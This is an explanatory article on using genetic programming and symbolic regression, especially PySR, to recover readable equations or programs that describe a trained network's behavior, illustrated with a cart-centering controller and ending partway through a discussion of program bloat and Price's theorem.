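# Evolutionary search for equations and programs that explain learned behavior

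## Learned behavior, symbolic hypotheses and what an explanation must do

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic whose settings, called weights, are determined by training on examples or rewards. No programmer writes the rule the network follows, and a person can seldom find it by reading the weights. Evolutionary search is one way to recover such a rule in readable form. A computer generates many short equations or programs, compares each with a record of what the network did, keeps the short ones that fit well, and alters and recombines them to make new candidates. The results are guesses about what the network has learned, each short enough for a person to work through by hand.

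The *target system* is whatever has the behavior that a researcher wants to explain. It may be a trained network, a game-playing agent, or a person or animal making choices in an experiment, since the method does not require a network. A *symbolic hypothesis* is a human-readable equation, rule set or program proposed as a description of how the target system maps inputs to outputs. A *surrogate* is any simpler model fitted to imitate the target system, either for all inputs or only near one. Many symbolic hypotheses begin as surrogates, and much of the trouble with them comes from treating a good imitation as an account of how the target system works.

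### A network that centers a cart

A cart rolls without friction on a straight track. Fifty times a second, a small network receives the cart's position x, in meters from the center (negative to the left), and its velocity v, in meters per second (positive to the right). The network computes a score. If the score is positive, a motor pushes the cart right; otherwise it pushes left. The motor always pushes with the same strength, changing the velocity by one meter per second every second. Training rewarded the network for bringing the cart to rest at the center quickly when it started up to three meters away, at speeds up to two meters per second.

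A symbolic hypothesis about this network could be an equation:

score = −x − v|v|/2

A cart that brakes from speed v at this rate travels v²/2 meters before it stops, so it should start braking when v²/2 equals the distance left to the center. The formula uses v|v| instead of v² to account for the direction of travel. When the cart is 3 meters left of the center and moving right at 1 m/s, the score is 2.5 and the motor pushes it to the right. When it is moving at the same velocity but is only 0.3 meters left of the center, the score is −0.2 and the motor brakes.

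An if-then rule is cruder and easier to remember: if the cart is moving faster than 1 m/s, push against its motion; otherwise push toward the center.

A hypothesis can also be a short program with memory. This one stores the last position and works out the velocity for itself:

```
velocity = (x - last_x) / 0.02
score    = -x - velocity * |velocity| / 2
last_x   = x
```

The record that a researcher gives to the search limits which of these it can find. To find the equation or the rule, the search needs only a table with x, v and the push at each moment. The pushes show only where the score changes sign, so recording the score itself, if the researcher can read it, gives the search more to work with. To find the program with memory, the search needs the rows in time order. If the researcher had only filmed the cart, the table would have no column for v, and something like the memory program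 would be about the best the search could find.

A researcher who has access to the network's internals can also record its activations, the values that its hidden units compute between input and output. *SymTorch* (Tan, Soubki and Cranmer, 2026) describes software that wraps one component of a trained network, runs sample data through, records what enters and leaves the component, and searches for a separate equation for each number that comes out. For the cart network, this would mean one equation in x and v for each hidden unit, and another for how the units combine into the score. Experiments on people and animals usually provide only the situations and the choices.

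### Describing, replacing and discovering

Researchers look for symbolic hypotheses with three aims, and a result that serves one of them can fail another.

The simplest aim is to describe the trained system as it is, including its mistakes. Where the network pushes the wrong way, a good description should predict the wrong push. The natural measure is *fidelity*, which is how closely a hypothesis reproduces the target system's outputs on given inputs, and it can depend heavily on which inputs are chosen. If the network's pushes match the equation's everywhere in the training range, the if-then rule gives the network's push in five out of six cases when the test states are spread evenly across that range, and in 35 out of 36 when the test is restricted to speeds below 1 m/s. The outputs also have to agree case by case. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models (2026)*, which tests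 simple rules as stand-ins for networks that make predictions from tables, therefore rejects a rule that reaches the network's accuracy by getting different examples right.

An explanation of a system can be accurate even if the system performs poorly. *Evolving Explanations* (2026) tested verbal explanations of equations found by symbolic regression, which searches for both the form and the constants of an equation that fits data. On one synthetic dataset, some of the equations fit poorly, accounting for as little as 12 percent of the variation in the data, yet 90 percent of the runs still converged on an accurate explanation of what the equation computes.

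Someone with the second aim wants to replace the network with the readable rule. The rule then has to do the job well, and high fidelity does not guarantee that it will. When the if-then rule controls the cart, the cart ends up swinging about half a meter to either side of the center indefinitely, because below 1 m/s the rule always pushes toward the center and never brakes on the approach. At low speed the rule disagrees with the network in only one state in 36, but those are the states in which the cart needs to brake. *Faithful to What?* (2025) reports a similar gap between fidelity and performance in ordinary prediction tasks. Linear surrogates that closely matched a network's outputs predicted the data worse than the network did, and in some cases worse than a linear model fitted directly to the data.

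Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that wherever a decision can do serious harm, it is better to replace a black box with a readable model than to explain it. An explanation that matched the original model completely would make the original unnecessary. Any other explanation is wrong for some inputs, and the user may not know which. Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use to estimate whether a person will be arrested again. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, but a list of three rules about age and past crimes is about as accurate. The argument is strongest for data like these, with a moderate number of meaningful columns, and Rudin grants that even defining a readable model is much harder for images. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, caution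 that the claim that a model is readable by design also needs to be checked.

The remaining aim is discovery, which means using the network to find a law of the world. In the cart example, the term v²/2 is such a law, because it gives the braking distance under a constant force. A law found this way can differ from what the network computes. Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases*, point out that networks built from ReLUs, a common type of unit, fit curves with straight pieces and continue in a straight line beyond their data. Suppose the cart network is built this way and was trained at speeds up to 2 m/s. It approximates v²/2 well in that range, then continues along its last straight piece, with a slope of about 2. At 4 m/s its score implies a braking distance of 6 meters, but the true distance is 8. If the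 cart is 7 meters left of the center and moving right at 4 m/s, the network still pushes right, while a controller using the equation would brake. In that state the equation describes the network incorrectly, but it controls the cart better because its braking distance is correct.

Tan and colleagues found something like this when they trained a network on one simulated path of the Lorenz system, a standard example of chaotic motion, and then fitted equations to the part of the network that had learned the dynamics. The network did best on the path it had trained on, but the equations predicted substantially better across 200 new paths. If the goal were to describe the network, that difference would count as error in the equations.

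A formula can also be informative about a network but useless as physics. Tan and colleagues describe 2025 work in which Vafa and colleagues applied symbolic regression to the predictions of transformers (the kind of network behind language models) that forecast planetary motion accurately. The search returned different force laws for different samples, and none was Newton's.

### Fidelity without faithfulness

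*Faithfulness* is how well a hypothesis describes the process that produces the outputs. A faithful hypothesis also predicts the effects of interventions, which are deliberate changes to the inputs or the inner workings. Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing people find an explanation. In *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022) surveyed the formulas that papers use to measure explanations and found the same word used for different quantities and different words used for the same one. They treat fidelity and faithfulness as a single property, but the cart example shows why it is useful to distinguish them.

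On recorded journeys, the memory program's velocity estimate is off by about a centimeter per second, because it averages over the last fiftieth of a second. Its push therefore differs from the network's only when the cart is almost exactly at the point where braking should begin, and on most journeys its fidelity will be close to perfect. Now suppose the velocity sensor breaks and reports zero whatever the cart does. The network has no memory, so it computes its score as if the cart were standing still and pushes toward the center all the way in, without braking. The memory program still brakes, because it never reads v. Anyone who had taken the program for an account of the network would have wrongly predicted that the network would brake too. The recordings could not have exposed this error, because in them v always agrees with the change in x.

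Rudin describes the same failure in a higher-stakes setting. Most models that predict re-arrest use age and criminal history but not race. Both factors correlate with race in the available data, so a surrogate that uses race can mimic such a model's predictions fairly well and still be a false explanation of how the model makes them. Rudin argues that the news organization ProPublica made this mistake when it fitted a linear model that included race to COMPAS scores and concluded that COMPAS itself depended on race. COMPAS is proprietary, so outsiders cannot inspect the model to check.

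The broken sensor shows that the test inputs were too narrow. If they include rows in which v and the change in x disagree, the memory program's fidelity drops, which is a good reason to test on varied inputs. But even high fidelity on varied inputs does not show how the network computes its pushes. The equation matches those pushes for every combination of x and v in the training range, yet no unit in the network squares a velocity; the units add up straight-line pieces. To claim that the network "computes its braking distance and compares it with the distance left", a researcher would need evidence from the activations, for example by forcing a hidden unit to another value and checking whether the push changes as the claim implies.

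Jacovi and Goldberg identify the assumption that would make this extra work unnecessary, which is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason the same way. The memory program is a small counterexample if the test covers only recorded journeys. Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue more generally in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a test on outputs supports conclusions only about differences that show up in outputs.

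Faithfulness is a matter of degree. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that because a readable explanation leaves things out, a determined critic will always find an input on which it fails, so it is more useful to ask how faithful it is, for which tasks and over which inputs. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), a study of when one language model can stand in for another, compares two models on their predictions, then on which inputs drive those predictions, then on their internal mechanisms. The same comparisons can be used to judge explanations of the cart network. On recorded journeys, the memory program makes the same predictions as the network, but different inputs drive them. Within the training range, the equation matches the network on both predictions and the inputs that drive them, and differs only in mechanism. It may be faithful enough for an engineer who wants to know when the cart will brake.

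### Gradients, and a short history

Much of the work on explaining networks uses gradients instead. A gradient measures how much an output changes for a small change in an input or an internal value. *Gradient-based interpretability* covers methods that use a network's gradients or train their explanatory parts by gradient descent, the same procedure of many small adjustments that trains the network. For the cart equation, the gradient of the score is −1 for position and −|v| for velocity. At 2 m/s, a small change in velocity therefore affects the score twice as much as an equal change in position, and at a standstill the velocity gradient is zero. These values show how much each input matters at one point, but they don't give the rule. Rudin makes this complaint about saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that matter to a classifier. On one photograph of a dog, the maps for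 "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" can look essentially the same. Other gradient methods examine a network's internal parts. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) uses gradients to approximate interventions on the connections within a language model, because carrying out each one separately takes too long in a large model. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) train a more readable substitute for some of a language model's layers and trace how its parts influence one another. They can correct the substitute so that its outputs on a given prompt match the original's exactly, but they warn that the two may still work by different mechanisms, so they test whether both respond alike to the same disturbance.

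The evolutionary approach is older than most of this work, and centering a cart was one of its early test problems. Koza and Keane (1990), in *Cart centering and broom balancing by genetically breeding populations of control strategy programs*, looked for the fastest way to center a cart with a push of fixed strength. They used genetic programming, which evolves a population of programs or expressions by selection, mutation and crossover. The evolved program was itself the controller, so there was no network to explain. Koza's 1992 book *Genetic Programming* established the method. Schmidt and Lipson (2009), in *Distilling Free-Form Natural Laws from Experimental Data*, applied it to motion-tracking data from oscillators and pendulums. For each system, their search returned about ten equations of different lengths, including the system's energy laws, and a person picked one. They said that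 the search had no prior knowledge of physics. Hillar and Sommer (2012), in *Comment on the Article “Distilling Free-Form Natural Laws from Experimental Data”*, disputed this because of how the search scored its candidates. In 2020 Cranmer and colleagues used the search to fit equations to the separate parts of a trained network. They recovered known force laws and found a new formula for how dark matter concentrates. By 2022 researchers had also begun using language models to write the new variants, which earlier systems had produced by random edits.

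## How genetic programming searches for an equation

A random edit to an equation usually makes it worse, but genetic programming makes progress by trying a huge number of edits and building on the few that help. *Interpretable Machine Learning for Science with PySR and SymbolicRegression.jl* (Cranmer, 2023) describes PySR, an open-source genetic programming package, in enough detail to follow a run step by step. SymTorch calls PySR to do the searching.

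This example uses a slightly different cart to keep the arithmetic simple. Its motor can push with any strength, and its network outputs the acceleration to apply. A researcher makes a table of the position x, the velocity v and the network's output for states spread evenly over the training range, up to 3 meters from the center and 2 m/s in either direction. Suppose the network has learned to output about −0.96·(x + v), with small deviations. PySR receives only the table. The losses below are rounded and illustrative, not from an actual run.

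### Expression trees

PySR stores each candidate equation as an expression tree. Variables and constants sit at the ends of the branches, and an operator sits wherever branches join. The expression c·(x + v) looks like this:

```
    ×
   / \
  c   +
     / \
    x   v
```

To evaluate the tree for c(x + v), the computer adds x and v, then multiplies the sum by c. The tree has five nodes, and by default PySR uses the node count as the expression's complexity. Users can change how much each type of node counts. Cranmer argues that the simplest expression is the one its reader finds easiest to interpret, so a function that is routine in particle physics may deserve a high complexity in fluid dynamics. Tan and colleagues count each sine or exponential as three nodes.

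Before the run, the researcher chooses which operators may appear in a tree. According to its *API Reference*, PySR currently allows addition, subtraction, multiplication and division by default, and limits trees to 30 nodes.

### Selection and variation

Cranmer's algorithm fills each population with random expressions of three nodes. For the cart, these might include −1.4·x, v − x, x·v and 3.2 + v. PySR computes each expression's loss, by default the mean squared difference between its output and the recorded push. The four losses are about 1.8, 5.1, 8.0 and 18. An expression that always gave zero would have a loss of 4.0, so only −1.4·x improves on that.

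PySR picks parents by tournament. It draws a random group from the population (12 expressions in the 2023 paper, 15 under current defaults) and ranks them. It selects the best one with a fixed probability, 0.9 in the paper and 0.982 now. If the best one isn't selected, PySR removes it from the group and gives the next best the same chance. This lets weaker expressions reproduce, but only occasionally, because a group of 15 is now more than half of the default population, which has shrunk from 1,000 expressions to 27.

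The ranking does not use the loss alone. PySR multiplies it by a penalty that depends on how common expressions of that size have recently been:

adjusted loss = loss × exp(frecency of the expression's complexity)

"Frecency" combines frequency and recency. If five-node expressions start to crowd out the rest, their adjusted loss rises, which gives shorter and longer expressions a better chance. Cranmer uses this adjustment because a search can settle early on the wrong form and then make only small improvements to it.

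Because a tournament compares average errors, an expression that is accurate only in a few unusual states tends to lose to one that is mediocre everywhere. Aldeia (2025), in *Current Challenges of Symbolic Regression*, describes an alternative called lexicase selection, which goes through the training rows in random order and keeps only the candidates that are best or nearly best on each row, until one remains. An expression that handles the rare states well can then become a parent.

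PySR copies the winning expression and usually mutates the copy. A mutation can add or delete a node, swap one operator or variable for another, change a constant, or occasionally replace the whole expression with a new random one. Suppose −1.4·x wins and a mutation replaces x with x + v. The result, −1.4·(x + v), has a loss of about 0.9, half that of its parent. If the mutation had replaced x with x·v instead, the loss would have risen to about 12.

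Under the current default weights, roughly half of all mutations are rotations, which regroup a tree without changing the order of its variables and constants. For example, a rotation turns x + v·c into (x + v)·c. The 2023 version of PySR sometimes rejected mutants that fitted worse than their parents, and did so more often as each round went on. This technique, called simulated annealing, is now off by default.

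Crossover takes two parents and swaps a randomly chosen subtree of one for a subtree of the other. If the parents are −1.4·x and x + v, swapping the x in the first for the whole of the second gives −1.4·(x + v) and x. But x + v would seldom be chosen as a parent, because on its own it pushes the cart away from the center and has a loss of about 17. Kahlmeyer, Giesen and colleagues point out in *Scaling Up Unbiased Search-based Symbolic Regression* (2025) that genetic programming relies on the assumption that expressions that fit well contain parts of the right answer. Here, x + v contains the most useful part but fits worse than almost every other expression in the population.

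Aldeia reports that researchers have long argued about whether crossover is useful, since there is no particular reason to expect a subtree that worked in one expression to work in another. PySR rarely uses crossover: it accounted for 1 percent of steps in the 2023 version and about 2.6 percent now.

The new expression replaces the oldest member of the population, not the worst. Cranmer adopted this rule from work on the automated design of neural networks, where it kept populations from converging too early. Even a very good expression eventually leaves the population, but its descendants may remain, and PySR separately records the best expressions it has found.

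### Constants, simplification and migration

An expression can have the right form and still fit badly because its constants are wrong. For example, the loss of c·(x + v) is about 0.9 when c = −1.4 but drops to 0.02 when c = −0.96. Early genetic programming drew constants at random and improved them only through evolution, which was slow. PySR still uses evolution to search for the form, but after each round it adjusts the constants with a few steps of BFGS, a standard optimization algorithm that uses the slope of the loss with respect to each constant. To save time, the current version adjusts each expression's constants this way with a probability of only 14 percent per iteration.

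Other systems handle constants differently. Aldeia describes a 2004 proposal by Keijzer to rescale an expression's output before measuring error, so that the expression needs only the right shape. With the best multiplier applied automatically, the loss of x + v would fall from 17 to 0.02, and crossover would have a good parent. Operon, one of the most accurate systems in benchmarks, attaches an adjustable constant to every variable and fits all the constants together. Its expressions often have more constants than they need.

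PySR also simplifies expressions between rounds, for instance by rewriting x + x + x as 3·x. This removes some of the useless parts that expressions gather as they evolve. Cranmer explains that simplifying after every mutation would be a mistake. For example, it would reduce x·x − x·x to zero. If PySR leaves that expression alone, one more mutation can turn it into x·x − x·y, which may be useful and might be hard to reach another way.

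PySR runs this process in several populations at once, 40 in the 2023 version and 31 by default now. They evolve separately, which lets PySR spread them over many processors and makes it less likely that they all get stuck on the same form. At the end of each iteration, PySR updates a "hall of fame" with the most accurate expression found so far at each complexity, then replaces some expressions in each population with copies from the other populations and the hall of fame. In the 2023 paper, each source replaced about 5 percent of a population. Now the hall of fame replaces about 6 percent and the other populations less than a tenth of a percent, so good expressions spread almost entirely through the hall of fame. According to PySR's *Features and Options*, more frequent exchange keeps every population close to the best current equations but allows less variety.

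After a set number of iterations, 100 by default, the search stops and returns the hall of fame.

### Choosing one equation

The researcher now has a list of equations of different lengths, and a longer one nearly always fits at least slightly better. One way to choose is to combine error and complexity in a single quantity, as *NestyNet. III. Symbolic Regression from Analytic Neural Surrogates* (2026) does in its statement of the problem. For N rows of cart data, with the errors averaged, the aim is to find the expression f that minimizes

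(1/N) Σ (pushᵢ − f(xᵢ, vᵢ))² + λ·C(f)

where C(f) is the complexity of f and λ sets the price of each node. The difficulty is choosing λ. Suppose the search has returned four expressions:

| Expression | Complexity | Loss | PySR's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 4.0 | |
| c·x | 3 | 1.2 | 0.60 |
| c·(x + v) | 5 | 0.02 | 2.05 |
| c·(x + v) + d·x | 9 | 0.018 | 0.03 |

If λ is 1, the minimum is c·x, which ignores velocity. If λ is 0.1, it is c·(x + v), and if λ is 0.0001, it is the nine-node expression. The data don't determine which value of λ is right.

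It is often better to look at the whole list. One expression beats another if it is at least as good on both error and complexity and strictly better on one. The *Pareto front* is the set of candidates that no other candidate beats. All four expressions in the table are on the front, but the starting expression v − x is not, because the constant 0 is shorter and has a lower loss. Some systems also use the front during the search. NSGA-II, a widely used selection method, carries the unbeaten expressions into the next generation before filling the remaining places. PySR instead uses the adjusted loss to choose parents and keeps the hall of fame mainly as a record.

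To suggest a single equation, PySR gives each expression on the front a score (unrelated to the score that the earlier cart network computed). It compares expression j with the next simpler one, j − 1:

score = −(ln lossⱼ − ln lossⱼ₋₁) / (complexityⱼ − complexityⱼ₋₁)

The score is high when a few extra nodes reduce the loss by a large factor. Going from c·x to c·(x + v) adds two nodes and divides the loss by 60, so the score is ln(60)/2, or about 2.05. Going from there to the nine-node expression adds four nodes and lowers the loss by only a tenth, so the score is about 0.03.

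By default, PySR also requires the selected expression's loss to be less than 1.5 times that of the most accurate expression. The limit here is 1.5 × 0.018 = 0.027. Since c·(x + v) has a loss of 0.02, it qualifies, and PySR selects it. If the nine-node expression had a loss of 0.01, the limit would be 0.015, and PySR would select the nine-node expression even though its score would be only 0.17. Users can turn the limit off and select by score alone, or take the most accurate expression.

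The nine-node expression is also longer than it needs to be. It gives x and v separate weights, which a·x + b·v does in seven nodes. If the search had found the shorter version, that version would have replaced the longer one on the front. The choice would not have changed, but the example shows that a front lists the best expressions the search has found, which may not be the best that exist.

Cranmer calls the choice of selection rule "somewhat arbitrary", and another sensible rule can select a different expression from PySR's. Aldeia describes a rule based on description length, which adds the information needed to write down the expression to the information needed to record its errors, and picks the smallest total. With 20 rows of cart data and normally distributed errors, reducing the loss from 0.02 to 0.018 saves about 1.5 bits, which is less than it takes to write down four more nodes.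 With 10,000 rows it saves about 760 bits, which is easily enough. PySR's score is the same in both cases because it does not depend on the number of rows. A researcher who wants the main pattern would probably prefer PySR's choice, while someone who wants to know whether the network weights position and velocity equally should look at the longer expression.

### How operators and inputs limit the search

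A search can find only equations that its operators can express. Virgolin and Pissis (2022), in *Symbolic Regression is NP-hard*, define the search space as every expression that can be built from a chosen set of operators, variables and constants. If the operators are addition, subtraction and multiplication, the search space contains only polynomials.

For example, the fixed-strength cart's score was −x − v|v|/2. No polynomial equals v|v|/2, because the slope of that curve is |v|, which has a sharp corner at v = 0, and the slope of a polynomial never has a corner. If the researcher leaves out the absolute value, the search can still find a good approximation, such as 0.31v + 0.18v³. At speeds up to 2 m/s, this gives the braking distance to within a tenth of a meter. At 4 m/s it gives nearly 13 meters, but the correct distance is 8. The researcher could not tell from the low error on the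 training range that the search had been unable to produce the right form.

Each added operator multiplies the number of possible trees, so including every operator that might help is not a good solution either. PySR's *Tuning and Workflow Tips* advises users to include only the operators they need and to avoid redundant ones, such as a general power alongside a square. PySR can also restrict how operators combine, for example by forbidding a sine inside another sine or allowing only a single constant or variable as an exponent. Users can define new operators, including conditional ones, which could allow the search to produce if-then rules.

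Adding inputs also increases the number of possible trees. With the four default operators and three possible leaves (x, v and a constant), there are 864 trees of five nodes and about 870,000 of nine. With 30 inputs instead of two, there are about 950,000 trees of five nodes and 100 billion of nine. More realistic formulas can be much longer. The longest target in a common physics benchmark has 40 nodes, and *NestyNet. III* puts the number of ways to label them at about 1.4 × 10³², even with the shape of the tree fixed.

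Many of these trees represent equivalent expressions, such as x + v and v + x. *The Inefficiency of Genetic Programming for Symbolic Regression* (2024) measured how this affects the search on two real single-input datasets, one on flow in rough pipes and one on the motion of galaxies. The problems were small enough to list every distinct expression up to a size limit, and removing duplicates shrank the search space by orders of magnitude. Genetic programming visited only a small fraction of the distinct expressions and kept evaluating expressions equivalent to ones it had already tried.

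When a table has many columns, PySR can first fit a conventional tree-based model and keep only the inputs that model relies on most. The search then takes far less computation, but an input dropped at this stage cannot appear in any equation, even if the target system uses it. Another option is to split the problem up. Tan and colleagues consider a formula in which one unknown function is nested inside another. If each function has N candidates, searching for both together involves N² combinations, while searching for each separately involves only 2N candidates. With a million candidates each, the total falls from a trillion to two million. To search separately, the researcher needs access to the value that passes between the two functions, which a network's activations can sometimes provide.

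Adding an input sometimes shortens the equation that the search has to find. If the researcher supplies a column for v|v|, the fixed-strength cart's rule shrinks from eight nodes to five. Kahlmeyer and colleagues automate this step with a method that generates short combinations of the inputs, tests whether each one makes the output easier for an ordinary regression model to predict, and adds the best ones as new columns before the search begins.

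### What the hardness proof implies

Symbolic regression is NP-hard, so a method that solved every case in polynomial time (time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size) would also give polynomial-time methods for a large class of problems for which nobody has found one. Virgolin and Pissis prove this by showing that symbolic regression can encode the unbounded subset sum problem, which is known to be NP-hard. That problem asks whether some collection of given numbers, with repeats allowed, adds up to a target.

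A symbolic regression method that always found the best-fitting expression would also solve every subset sum problem. For example, the problem of adding some of the numbers 6, 10 and 15 to reach 31 becomes a table with one row, in which the inputs are 6, 10 and 15 and the output is 31. If only addition is allowed, every possible expression is a sum of inputs, and x₁ + x₂ + x₃ fits perfectly. If the output is 29, no expression fits, because no combination of 6, 10 and 15 adds up to 29. Allowing constants does not avoid the difficulty, because a second row in which all the inputs and the output are zero forces any added constant to be zero.

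The result rules out a fast method that is guaranteed to find the best expression in every case, unless P = NP. It does not show that typical cases are hard. The hard cases in the proof need one input for each number in the subset sum problem, so the number of inputs grows with the size of the problem. The proof therefore does not show that finding a rule for a cart with two inputs is hard. Cranmer writes that symbolic regression is NP-hard even for low-dimensional data, which goes beyond what this proof establishes.

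The proof also requires an exact fit, so it does not rule out fast methods that come within, say, 1 percent. It covers only the error on the training data, with no penalty for complexity, and does not address whether the best-fitting expression is the true law or would work on new data. The same limit applies to all search methods, so the proof gives no reason to prefer evolution. It does justify settling for a search without guarantees when the space is large.

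Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Prove Symbolic Regression is NP-hard by Symbol Graph*, object that the proof uses only sums, while real symbolic regression involves expressions like sin(x² + 2x³). Sums are enough for the general problem, in which the user may choose any set of operators, because a method that works for every choice must also work when the only operator is addition. The objection does raise a fair question about larger fixed sets of operators. Song and colleagues offer a new proof based on finding trees in a graph, but they mainly show how to express symbolic regression as a problem of this kind. A hardness proof must do the reverse and express any such graph problem as symbolic regression.

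### Other ways to encode a program

Trees are the most common encoding, but a tree has to recompute a subexpression each time it appears. For example, Kahlmeyer and colleagues rewrite x⁴ + x³ as x²(x² + x). This version needs four operators as a tree, which computes x² twice, but only three as a graph in which several nodes can use the same result. Cartesian genetic programming evolves graphs of this kind. It stores a program as a fixed-length list of numbered nodes, and each entry names an operator and the earlier nodes that supply its inputs. Nodes with no connection to the output have no effect, but they can keep mutating, and a later mutation may connect them.

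Linear genetic programming evolves a sequence of instructions that read and write a few storage slots, so it suits programs with memory. It could represent the three-line program that remembered the cart's last position if one slot kept its value from one time step to the next. An ordinary expression tree has nowhere to store the last position, so the researcher would have to add it to the table as another input.

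In grammar-based methods, the researcher writes rules for which expressions are allowed, and the search produces only those. Virgolin and Pissis note that researchers often use these methods to keep units of measurement consistent. Such a grammar would reject the expression PySR selected for the cart, because x + v adds meters to meters per second. It would allow the seven-node expression a·x + b·v, because the constants can have units. PySR can check units without a grammar by adding a large penalty, 1,000 by default, to the loss of any expression whose units do not match.

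### Searching without evolution

Other symbolic regression methods also look for short formulas that fit, but they do not breed a population. SINDy starts from a list of terms that the researcher supplies, such as x, v and v|v|, and looks for a weighted sum that uses only a few of them. This would be quick for either cart if the right terms were on the list. Unlike genetic programming, SINDy cannot build a new term by nesting one function inside another.

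The systematic search method of Kahlmeyer and colleagues draws random graph shapes, tries every possible assignment of operators to each one, and fits the constants. They found that it recovered known formulas from benchmark data more often than leading methods did, including genetic programming. On its own it works only for small expressions, so they combined it with the added columns described above.

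Neural methods train a network to write formulas. Some train it on the problem at hand and reward it for producing expressions that fit. Others train a transformer in advance on many datasets with known formulas, so that it can propose a formula for a new dataset directly. This can be fast, but it depends on the training data including similar problems. Bayesian methods sample expressions according to how well they fit the data and how plausible they are before the data is considered. One of them, as Kahlmeyer and colleagues describe, estimates plausibility from 4,080 expressions in Wikipedia articles.

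Genetic programming has performed well against these alternatives. Virgolin and Pissis report that several of the best methods in SRBench, a benchmark with more than 250 datasets, were forms of it, and *Decision-Making under Combinatorial Risk* (2026) still describes the best versions as highly competitive. The approaches also increasingly overlap. *GESR* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) keeps the evolutionary loop but uses two trained neural networks to guide its edits. One takes the data and an expression with some symbols hidden, and predicts the missing symbols. The other selects which subtrees two parents should exchange. The paper reports that this makes the search 33 percent more efficient.

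## Why evolved programs grow, and how growth is limited

Expressions usually get longer as they evolve. Some of this growth is useful, since a three-node expression can rarely describe a trained network. But in many populations, the expressions keep growing long after the fit has stopped improving. *Bloat* is growth in program size without a matching gain in fit.

For the cart with the adjustable motor, PySR selected −0.96·(x + v). A search that puts no price on length could just as well have returned this:

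−0.96·(x + v + (x − x)·(v·v + 3))

Both expressions give the same push in every state because x − x is always zero, but the short one has 5 nodes and the long one has 15. The part v·v + 3 cannot affect the output here, and researchers call such parts inactive code or introns.

Inactive code can be harder to spot than this. In −0.96·(x + max(v, x − 9)), the max term looks like a safety rule for a cart far from the center. But x is at most 3 meters in the training range, so x − 9 is at most −6, while v is at least −2. The max term therefore equals v in every row of the table, and the rule never takes effect.

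Bloat can go very far. *Long-Term Evolution of Genetic Programming Populations* (2017) describes runs on the 6-multiplexer, a standard test problem in which two binary inputs select which of four others to output. Nearly all the runs ended early because the programs had reached a hard limit of a million nodes. They kept growing after the search had found a perfect program, and even after every program in the population had the same fitness. (Fitness is a score that is higher for better programs, so it runs in the opposite direction to loss.)

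### Competing explanations

One explanation is that inactive code protects a program's offspring. Crossover replaces a random subtree, which usually does harm. In the 15-node cart expression, five nodes belong to v·v + 3, so a third of all replacements don't change the output. In the five-node expression, nearly every replacement does. The longer parent is no better at predicting the push, but more of its offspring are as good as it is, so its descendants tend to survive. *On The Nature Of The Phenotype In Tree Genetic Programming* (2024) cites several studies in support of the premises that random edits are more likely to worsen a program than improve it and that a large share of crossovers leave fitness unchanged. The million-node runs also fit this account. Even when all the parents were perfect, crossover produced some worse offspring, and removing the smaller trees was enough to keep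 the average size rising.

*Fitness Causes Bloat* (Langdon and Poli, 1997) explains growth by the number of possible programs at each length. Late in a run, improvements are rare, and selection removes programs worse than the current best. The new programs that survive are mostly different ways of writing equally good ones, and there are far more long ways than short ones. With PySR's four default operators, and x, v and a constant as possible leaves, there are about a thousand times as many trees of nine nodes as of five. For several simple kinds of program, including those built only from logic gates, researchers have shown that beyond a certain length the share of programs that compute any given function hardly changes. The number that compute it therefore grows about as fast as the total, and a search that ignores length drifts toward longer programs.

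The third candidate, crossover bias, concerns tree sizes. When two trees swap subtrees, one gains exactly the nodes that the other loses, so crossover on its own leaves the average size alone. It does change the spread. Poli, Langdon and Dignum (2006), in *On the Limiting Distribution of Program Sizes in Tree-based Genetic Programming*, found in theory and experiment that repeated crossover pushes a population toward a fixed distribution of sizes. If every operator takes two inputs, the share of trees with n operators approaches

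Pr(n) = (1 − 2p) · C(2n + 1, n) · (1 − p)ⁿ⁺¹ · pⁿ

where C(2n + 1, n) is the number of ways to choose n things from 2n + 1, and p depends on the average size. For an average of 15 nodes, p is about 0.36. About 18 percent of the trees are then a single node, and 40 percent have five nodes or fewer, balanced by a few very large ones.

A single-node tree cannot describe the cart network, so selection discards such trees and the survivors' average size rises. Crossover then produces more tiny trees, selection discards them too, and the average rises again. Dignum and Poli (2008), in *Crossover, Sampling, Bloat and the Harmful Effects of Size Limits*, call this repeated sampling of short programs the root cause of bloat. As this account predicts, bloat is worse if crossover has time to spread out program sizes before selection begins.

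These explanations are hard to separate because all of them depend on selection. *On The Nature Of The Phenotype* cites a 1994 finding by Tackett that programs grow in proportion to selection pressure and do not bloat when the search ignores fitness. Any of the three explanations would predict this. Runs without crossover are more informative. *Fitness Causes Bloat: Mutation* (1998) used mutation alone to evolve programs that steer a simulated ant along a broken trail of food. These programs still bloated under selection, so crossover bias cannot be the whole cause. Langdon, Soule and colleagues (1999) tested the protection account in *The Evolution of Size and Shape* and found it incomplete. They too point to the shape of the search space. Bloat probably has more than one cause in most runs. In PySR, which rarely uses crossover, crossover bias should matter least.

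### An equation for growth

Whatever the cause, average size can rise only if selection favors longer programs. Poli and McPhee (2008), in *Covariant Parsimony Pressure for Genetic Programming*, connect this to Price's theorem, a result from evolutionary biology about how selection changes the average of a trait. Suppose each program's chance of becoming a parent is proportional to its fitness, and crossover leaves the mean size unchanged. Then

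expected change in mean size = Cov(size, fitness) / mean fitness

The covariance is the average of size times fitness, minus the product of the two averages. It is positive when longer programs tend to be fitter. Take a population of three programs:

| Size | Fitness | Chance of selection | Fitness minus 0.04 per node |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.0 | 27.8% | 0.8 |
| 10 | 1.2 | 33.3% | 0.8 |
| 15 | 1.4 | 38.9% | 0.8 |

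The mean size is 10 nodes and the mean fitness is 1.2. The covariance of size and fitness is 0.67, so the mean size should grow by 0.67/1.2, or about 0.56 nodes, in one generation. Weighting each program's size by its chance of selection gives the same answer, a new mean of 10.56. At that rate, the average program would gain 56 nodes in 100 generations.

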